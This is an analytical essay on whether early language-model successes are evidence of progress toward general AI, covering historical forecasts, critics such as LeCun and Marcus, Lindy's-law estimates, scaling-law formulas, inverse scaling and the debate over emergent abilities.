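To infer from the early success of chatbots that the same method will lead to far more capable AI, we must also assume that nothing will stop the method before it gets there. An argument that leaves out this premise is incomplete, but that doesn't show that the method will fail.

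Early results can still be evidence. Their weight depends on how much more likely they would be if the method can reach the goal than if it can't:

odds after = odds before × P(results | can reach it) ÷ P(results | cannot)

Suppose someone gives a method a 10% chance of reaching its goal, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees a result that is three times as likely if the method can reach the goal as if it can't. The odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. The monkey's climb doesn't change the odds, since monkeys would climb trees just as often whether or not trees reached the moon. Much of the dispute over chatbots is about how much more likely their success would be if the method could lead to general intelligence. People who think fluent conversation requires understanding will treat it as strong evidence of progress towards general intelligence, while people who think imitation is enough will give it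 very little weight.

### How earlier first steps turned out

In 1965 Dreyfus cited chess as a case of stagnation, because no program could yet play at amateur level. The program MacHack later beat him, as a review of his book in The New York Review of Books noted. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gave one section the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess" and followed it with "Nor Can Dreyfus". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion. Like the programs of the 1960s, it worked mainly by searching through possible moves, but it ran on far faster hardware.

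The work on computer chess that Dreyfus doubted therefore did lead to a program that beat the world champion. But Mitchell notes that people also hailed that program, Deep Blue, as the first step of an AI revolution, and its search methods play little part in today's chatbots. Successes in computer chess were good evidence that programs would get better at chess, but poor evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Anyone who accuses a forecaster of the first-step fallacy, or defends one against the charge, therefore has to specify which ability the forecast is about.

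Machine translation succeeded with a different method from the one it started with. Centrone and colleagues show how several generations of software would handle one ambiguous passage: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A program that applies fixed rules to one sentence at a time may well take "duck" to mean the bird. In their illustration, a statistical program trained on translated texts gives a probability of 0.9 that "duck" is a verb, because "football" is nearby. A language model relates each word to the others in the passage, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text.

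The enthusiasts of the 1950s were wrong about when and how the goal would be reached. Bar-Hillel was right that dictionaries and grammar rules would not be enough, but wrong that the goal was out of reach. He did not foresee that software could extract from text a usable substitute for knowledge of the world, without anyone writing that knowledge down as rules.

The perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, does not fit Dreyfus's argument neatly. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see and write. Mitchell gives this as an early example of overconfidence, and for decades neural networks fell far short of the prediction. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only very limited problems, and the networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on simple examples but not on complex ones. Then, from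 about 2010, much more data, faster chips and better training methods made large networks work. Neural networks can now talk, see and write, so the Navy was right about the direction, but these abilities took more than half a century to arrive.

### The obstacles named for language models

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Jevin West, who studies how information spreads, make the charge against language models in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson for students written around the start of 2025. They describe optimists as admitting that models can't yet do mathematics, write good scientific papers or stop making things up, but adding each time that the models will only get better. Bergstrom and West expected some improvement, then fundamental limits. Nearly two years later, most of their list can be checked against events.

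AI progressed quickly in mathematics. Gemini won an Olympiad gold medal in July 2025, and OpenAI's models have since solved open problems. Developers made this progress largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. An optimist who predicted that more text and bigger networks would bring this progress was therefore partly wrong about the cause, though the progress did come.

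The evidence from scientific papers is less clear. In March 2025 the company Sakana AI reported that its system had written a paper that scored high enough in peer review to be accepted at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana had submitted three papers, and workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the conferences that host them. The solutions to open problems are better evidence that a model can produce something worth publishing. But they come from mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without running an experiment, so they are weaker evidence of what a model can do in biology or economics.

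Models still make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame this partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. OpenAI's post on the paper compares two of the company's smaller models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75% of the time. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%. It gave slightly fewer right answers than o4-mini, 22% against 24%, so it made fewer errors because it guessed less, not because it knew more.

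Rare situations are harder to judge. Bergstrom and West quote the writer Ted Chiang, who points out that a self-driving car with millions of miles of training can still hit an overturned truck, while a person on a first driving lesson would know to stop. Mitchell lists confident but failed forecasts of self-driving cars by 2020. By 2025 Waymo was running driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving with estimates for human drivers in the same places and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions.

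Waymo's cars do not run on a chatbot. The company limits them to areas it has mapped and has staff who can advise a car remotely. It has therefore worked around rare situations more than it has solved them. Language models have also improved on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI is a set of grid puzzles, each with its own rule, which the researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on the original version, and a preview of o3 scored 76% in December 2024. Unlike a car that meets an overturned truck, though, a model given one of these puzzles is told that there is a rule to find.

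Estimates of the supply of human text differ about tenfold. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers could exhaust between 2026 and 2032. LeCun puts nearly all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens. The supply is finite on either estimate, but developers have found ways to get more from it. In Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, the model answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the source text, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten machine-written paraphrases of it.

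Those paraphrases are themselves the output of a model, and Bergstrom and West warn that training on such output leads to "model collapse". They compare it to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, until only static remains. Each model under-represents rare material, so the next one sees less of it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that the outcome depends on whether the new data replace the old or join them. For a simple statistical model, they proved that if each generation trains only on the output of the last, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If each generation trains on all the data so far, the multiplier is

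1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Developers can keep their old text and filter what they add, so the photocopier is a poor picture of their position, and the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 does not look like collapse.

Bergstrom and West's warning about searching a polluted web has held up better. In January 2025 they asked Google what $50 an hour comes to in a year. Forty hours a week for 52 weeks gives $104,000, but Google's AI summary took its figures from a jobs site and gave an average of $67,254. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with false claims circulating online. In August 2025 the leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year the chatbots had begun to search the web more and stopped declining to answer.

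### The case for a different kind of system

Sceptics who accept this record can still say that it contains no general intelligence. LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, told an audience in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). In a lecture at Brown University that spring, he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026), so he has a financial interest in this argument, as the executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have in the opposite one.

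LeCun wants a system to have a world model, which predicts the results of an action. The system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts images or other input into a compact internal description and learns to predict how that description will change. It doesn't predict every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

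He supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports. At about three bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens of text come to some 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has already taken in as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

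The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains. Vision is much more repetitive than text, since one moment looks almost the same as the next. Children born blind miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence, though they learn by touching things and moving. The conclusion also covers only text, and developers already train their leading models on images and on the results of the models' own attempts at tasks. In an earlier podcast, from 2025, which Xataka quotes, LeCun described a language model as a system with gigantic memory and retrieval that does not invent new solutions. That claim holds up less well, because it is difficult to reconcile with the solutions to open mathematical problems.

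The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects general AI to combine deep learning with something else, and he has long favoured symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and variables. In July 2025 he argued that models such as OpenAI's o3, which write and run programs while working on a question, had already vindicated him. If he is right, developers added part of what was missing to language models without abandoning their existing approach.

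Many researchers share some of this doubt. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The 475 respondents answered before the Olympiad gold medal and the solutions to open problems. They may also have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning counts as a current approach.

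### How long would a new paradigm take?

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares offer the sceptics a reply that accepts, for the sake of argument, that language models will fall short. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they are warning about superintelligence reached by any route, and that they discuss language models because that approach is the one now working. They add that the field is good at overcoming obstacles. For example, critics used to object that a language model works in a single pass and cannot reason at length, but reasoning models have since overcome that limit.

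This is logically sound. The chance of superintelligence by some date is the chance that language models reach it plus the chance that only something else does, and LeCun's argument lowers only the first. But the second needs its own support, and a record of overcoming obstacles is weak support because the obstacles already overcome may have been the easier ones, as Bar-Hillel said of translation.

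Alexander tries to put a number on it in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026. He asks how far back the sceptics think the field went wrong. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace language models, so on his view the field needs an advance about as big as the one of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A more thorough sceptic might want an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. He then applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for t years will probably last about t more. Alexander doesn't state a formula, but a standard version of the law gives his figures:

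P(new paradigm within s years) = s ÷ (t + s)

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander stresses the 25% column because its three to five years is about how long people who think language models are enough expect general AI to take. He is right that needing a new paradigm does not mean general AI is far off. He does not mention the last column, where the same formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer.

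Lindy's law predicts the next advance only from the time since the last one and ignores anything else known about the field. Alexander's list of landmarks has the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and then nothing until 2010. In 1977, the law would have given even odds of another landmark by 1987 and a 23% chance of none before 2010. The long gap therefore doesn't refute the law, but a rule compatible with both dates is not much help to a planner.

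The average rate of advances depends on which discoveries are counted. Alexander's list includes deep learning, the transformer, and the training methods behind the chatbots of 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024. If advances arrive at random, once every m years on average, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5/m). Counting from 1967 gives an m of about 14 and a chance of 30%. Counting from 2010 gives an m of about 4.7 and a chance of 66%, though the latest entries are much smaller advances than deep learning was. The next advance also may not be the one general AI is missing. If general AI needs two more, the 66% falls to 29%.

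Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first. He answers that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the pace of discovery about constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found this pattern in computer chips, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady progress therefore depends on funding, which AI lost in Britain and the United States after critical official reports in 1973. For now the number of AI researchers is growing very fast, which supports Alexander's answer.

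His boldest claim is that a new method would start from wherever language models stopped and improve at the same rate. He says the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because developers had to scale up, and that the data centres now exist. The chips would suit most designs based on neural networks, but the data might not, because a system that learns by acting in the world could need a kind of experience that nobody has collected on the scale of the internet's text.

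### When an early stage is evidence

On 5 October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in 39 minutes and landed because he was out of fuel. The brothers' longest flight in 1903 had covered 852 feet. An observer in 1905 had good reason to expect that aeroplanes would soon cross the English Channel, as one did in 1909, because the early flights met four conditions:

1. A measured quantity was improving. Here it was the distance flown.
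2. Someone knew the cause of the improvement. The Wrights had learned to control the aircraft in turns and had made the engine more reliable.
3. The cause had room to continue. Nothing prevented a larger fuel tank or a stronger engine.
4. The quantity was linked to the ability in question. Crossing some 22 miles of sea takes little more than flying that far dependably.

The same flights were no evidence that an aeroplane would reach the moon. Altitude records rose too, and engineers knew why, but wings and propellers need air, so the climb could not continue beyond the atmosphere. For chess programs, the missing condition was the link to the goal. Their ratings rose for decades as computers got faster, but nothing connected a chess rating to the ability to hold a conversation. When a condition is missing, the goal is still possible, as the history of translation shows, but the early successes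 are not a reason to expect it.

Developers record a language model's loss throughout training, so they have a quantity to track. The causes of improvement are broadly known (more compute, better data and new training methods), but people dispute how much each contributes. How much further models can improve depends on money, chips and text, and on whether developers can keep finding substitutes for whatever runs short. The link between loss and ability is the hardest part to establish, because a predicted fall of a tenth in the loss isn't enough to show whether the next model will be able to run a business.

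## How well does scale predict loss, and what does loss say about ability?

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss quite accurately from much smaller models trained in the same way. Since 2020 they have fitted formulas that relate loss to scale, and companies now use these formulas to plan very expensive training runs. Loss is much less reliable for predicting what a model can do.

### Power laws

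Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of scale lowers it by the same percentage. For training compute C, the law is

loss = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how software splits it into tokens. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a cut of some 3%. The exponents for parameters and data are 0.076 and 0.095, so doubling either one cuts the loss by 5 or 6%, as long as the other is plentiful. These are small gains. At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times as much.

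The law for compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. So a developer could train several models with little compute, fit a straight line to their losses on a graph with logarithmic axes, and extend it to predict the loss of a model trained with much more. The line can't continue forever, because loss on real text can't get close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but accepted that it had to come.

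### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the floor that no model can go below.
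- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from using a network with only N parameters, which cannot match the ideal predictor exactly.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from stopping the training after D tokens.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in natural logarithms. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, they give

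L = 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.311 ≈ 2.18

Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens take a hundred times the compute, and the result is

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The smaller model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 8.9 equally likely tokens, and the larger model's to a choice among 6.9. The part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.49 to 0.25. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again, to 0.12, so each such increase lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before.

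DeepMind built a model of the larger size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, to test how best to divide compute between parameters and data. It named the model Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier training schedule, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and so made extra parameters look like a better use of compute than extra data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute as Chinchilla, but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, higher than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher in every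 part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

### How much the constants matter

The formula has held up better than its original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

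They found two reasons for the difference. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text of the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The new constants imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70.

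| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, Hoffmann's constants | Loss, Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two versions nearly agree on the smallest model in the table, which lies within the range of the original experiments, but differ more on the larger ones. The gap is much wider for some questions, such as how much data a model needs. With Hoffmann's constants, a model with 7 billion parameters would match GPT-3's predicted loss after about 3 trillion tokens, but with Besiroglu's it would need more than 300 trillion, about Epoch AI's estimate of all the good public text in existence. On those constants, a model that small can barely reach GPT-3's loss even with unlimited data, so a tiny change in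 the target loss greatly changes the number of tokens needed.

### Beyond the range of the fit

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss, made by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the final loss on internal code that had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI checked the forecast itself, and it published neither GPT-4's size nor its compute. Still, a forecast across four orders of magnitude, made before the result existed, is much better evidence that scale predicts loss than a curve fitted to finished runs.

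OpenAI had trained the small models by the same method as the large one and had worked to make its methods behave alike at every scale. Without that care, the line can bend. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in their own data, so forecasts based on the smallest runs differed from those based on the largest. A formula can also fit a set of runs closely and still be much less accurate outside their range. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula fitted the runs with an R² of 0.995 (1 would be perfect), but its errors far outside the fitted range were about three times those inside it. A newer formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's had about half the Chinchilla formula's error inside the range but was hardly more accurate far outside it.

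Outsiders can't easily check whether the law still holds for the largest runs of 2025 and 2026. They would need the compute and loss of several models that one developer trained with the same recipe, and leading companies rarely publish all of that. METR's lines through OpenAI's loss figures don't settle the question, because they relate loss to date, not to compute. The nearly flat stretch before 2026 could mean that scaling had stopped working, or that OpenAI was using its extra compute for post-training. The steep stretch since then could come from more compute or from research that changed the law's constants. The renewed fall is evidence that the loss had not reached its floor by 2025.

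### From loss to a test score

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems in which the model writes a short Python function and a program checks whether it works. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that, averaged over problems, the logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute:

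average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where a and k are positive constants. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute divides the left side by three. A pass rate of 0.1% then becomes 10%, 46% and 77% over three such increases. The law is smooth, but anyone watching only the pass rate would see a long stretch near zero and then a rapid climb.

The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, even if just once in a thousand attempts, because a success rate of zero can't be extrapolated. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and, before GPT-4's training ended, recorded predictions based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It reports that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that the others were almost as good, except for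 the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is an impressive result for most of the test. But the smaller models had shown too little skill to measure on the 15 missing problems, so the experiment could not show whether an ability that small models lack can be predicted. Any forecast of a benchmark score from a series of smaller models faces the same difficulty.

### When larger models do worse

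OpenAI gave the task "hindsight neglect" as an example of what remained hard to predict. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet loses $89.50 on average, so he made a bad decision and got lucky. The prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Judging by the outcome alone fits all of those examples but gives the wrong answer here.

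Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending that trend to GPT-4 would have wrongly predicted a further decline, though OpenAI did not publish such a forecast.

The task came from a public contest for examples of inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as a model's training loss gets better. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, after checking them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. People found the tasks easy. The researchers suggest four causes:

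- A larger model has memorised more text and may recite it against instructions. Asked to end a famous quotation differently, it gives the usual ending.
- It imitates faults in its training text more closely, such as common errors in logic.
- It does an easier task that resembles the real one. Given a question with "not" added, it answers the question without the "not".
- It picks up a misleading pattern from correct examples, as in hindsight neglect.

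Before GPT-4 came out, researchers at Google had found that many of these trends reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. On six tasks, including hindsight neglect, performance fell with size and then rose again, which they call U-shaped scaling. Four tasks kept getting worse, and one improved throughout.

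Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that interferes with the intended one. In hindsight neglect, a small model guesses, a medium-sized one judges the bet by its outcome, and a large one works out its expected value. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The recovery was incomplete, since on several tasks the largest model still scored no better than the smallest. But when they put a single solved example in the prompt, the four remaining downward trends became U-shaped or flat, so part of the problem was how the testers had posed the tasks.

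Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as McKenzie and colleagues found on a task that required models to ignore instructions inserted in their input. So a falling score on one task is weak evidence that larger models will fail at it, and a rising score may not keep rising as models grow.

### What an average conceals

Loss is an average over every token, so it can fall smoothly while individual abilities rise, stall or decline. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The model goes from failing most sums to getting most of them right. The surprisal of those tokens falls by ln 9, about 2.2, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00022. In the worked example, the loss fell by 0.25 between the model with 7 billion parameters and the one with 70 billion, more than a thousand times as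 much, so the improvement at sums would not be visible in the loss curve.

Something similar happened with two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla. On the web pages in the Pile, Chinchilla's loss was only about 3% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The change varied greatly by subject. Chinchilla rose from 49% to 67% in conceptual physics, stayed at 41% in machine learning and fell from 43% to 39% in econometrics. Each subject has a modest number of questions, so the small changes may be due to chance, but the gain in physics is too large for that.

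### Thresholds in loss

Loss may still be a better guide to ability than size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same text corpus, tokenization and network design. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached it with more parameters or more data. This helps explain why Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, could beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU after training on more and better text.

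On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss dropped to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

All-or-nothing marking could produce such a pattern, so Du and colleagues also scored the two exams with measures that give partial credit. The probability the models gave the right answer stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value for giving each of four options an equal chance. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without yet giving more probability to the right ones.

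The researchers therefore proposed to define an emergent ability by loss, as one that models have if their loss is below a certain threshold and lack if it is above. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined it by model size. The two definitions are compatible, because a formula such as Hoffmann's converts a loss threshold into a parameter threshold for any given amount of data.

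The evidence for a common threshold is weaker than agreement across four tests suggests. The 28 models that the team trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer all stayed near chance on these tests, so the threshold comes from three longer runs. The four tests are also closer to two independent tests, because the Chinese mathematics problems are translations of the English ones and both exams are multiple-choice tests of school and professional knowledge. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

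The main difficulty for forecasters is that they can't detect a loss threshold until a model crosses it. A developer whose models all have a loss of 2.3 or more sees only scores no better than guessing, and can't tell whether the next model will begin to pass a given test or whether no model of this kind ever will. Du and colleagues warn that new thresholds may not appear at larger scales.

### Equal loss, different ability

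How closely loss matches scores also depends on what the team held fixed. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with equal loss performed differently after further training because their designs differed, and in which low loss did not lead to good results once the training text changed.

Later evidence supports this. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters to fit an S-shaped curve for each of 66 tasks, predicting accuracy from average loss. They then applied the curves to other models using each model's true loss, so any error came from the step from loss to accuracy. The errors were about four times as large on two other model families as on new runs from the original family. Both other families had different training text, and one used a different kind of network. Some of their models were also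 much larger than those used to fit the curves, so differences between families may not account for the whole error.

In the same study, Hu and colleagues tested whether averaging was the cause. They trained three small networks to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy. One also received the average probability that the model assigned to the correct tokens, one received 256,000 of those probabilities separately, and one received neither. The network given the separate probabilities was the most accurate on all ten benchmarks for which they list results. On eight of the ten, the network given the average did worse than the one given no information about the loss. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026.

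These results bear on Pachocki's proposal that all developers report log-perplexity. Within one company that keeps its text and methods the same, a lower log-perplexity is a fair sign of a more capable model. But two companies could report the same log-perplexity, even on the same test text, for models with quite different abilities.

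## Do abilities appear suddenly, or only seem to?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Tom Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports how each size did on arithmetic, using 2,000 random problems of each kind and prompts that began with solved examples. The full model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while the next size down, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than one in ten.

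Memorised answers do not explain the difference. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a digit, a mistake people make when they work a sum out. Over the next two years researchers reported many similar rises, which they called emergent abilities. They then began to debate whether the models had really changed suddenly or the tests had only made it look that way.

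### The first jumps

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, put the addition result beside two others.

| Task | Models | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, where guessing gives 25% | Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
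| Writing short programs | A Google series | 6% at 68 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size | 13% at 138 billion |

Some researchers argued that a model's performance on a single task is harder to predict than its average across many tasks, just as a day's weather is harder to predict than the average for the season. They feared that harmful abilities could also appear abruptly, with no warning from smaller models.

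Models now do all three tasks routinely. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B scored 100% on simple additions and subtractions. That model has fewer parameters than the version of GPT-3 that scored 8%, though Meta trained it with far more compute. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in 2023, and coding agents now write programs far longer than those in Google's test.

A much larger set of cases came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Its creators measured how sudden a rise was by dividing the total rise in a task's score by the typical step from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). If five models score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60, the result is 60 ÷ 15 = 4. If they score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60, it is 59 ÷ 1 = 59. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists recognising figures of speech and identifying chemical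 elements among the tasks with sudden rises. A weakness of the measure is that even a small rise gets a high value if it follows a nearly flat stretch. For example, scores of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3 give 20.

### A definition and a list

A 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that only larger models have and that cannot be predicted from the scores of smaller models. On a graph, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. Two of the researchers sorted BIG-bench's 210 tasks by eye into those that improved steadily, those that stayed flat and those that fitted the definition. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists cases from large sets of tasks such as BIG-bench and from individual papers.

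The abilities appeared at very different scales. Training a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters and 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. No model succeeded at Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, until the largest version of PaLM, which was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 30,000 times as much compute.

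After GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, OpenAI suggested that the network's design, or its training to predict only the next token, might be the cause, and proposed a network that reads in both directions. PaLM then scored above chance with the same general design as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues use the case to show that a flat score at one scale is poor evidence that the approach can't work at a larger one.

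The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how a model is designed and trained. Chinchilla rose above chance on MMLU with 70 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, though the two took about the same compute. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than guessing on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, though both had more than twice as many parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They accept that later methods may bring an ability to smaller models, so their thresholds apply only to particular families of models.

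### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how people mark the tests. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
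|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

If these rows represent four models of increasing size, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the models grow. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the first model cannot do the task at all and that the ability appears with the third or fourth.

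Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. Let the loss per token fall as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that it equals (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of one correct token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and for an answer of L tokens

accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

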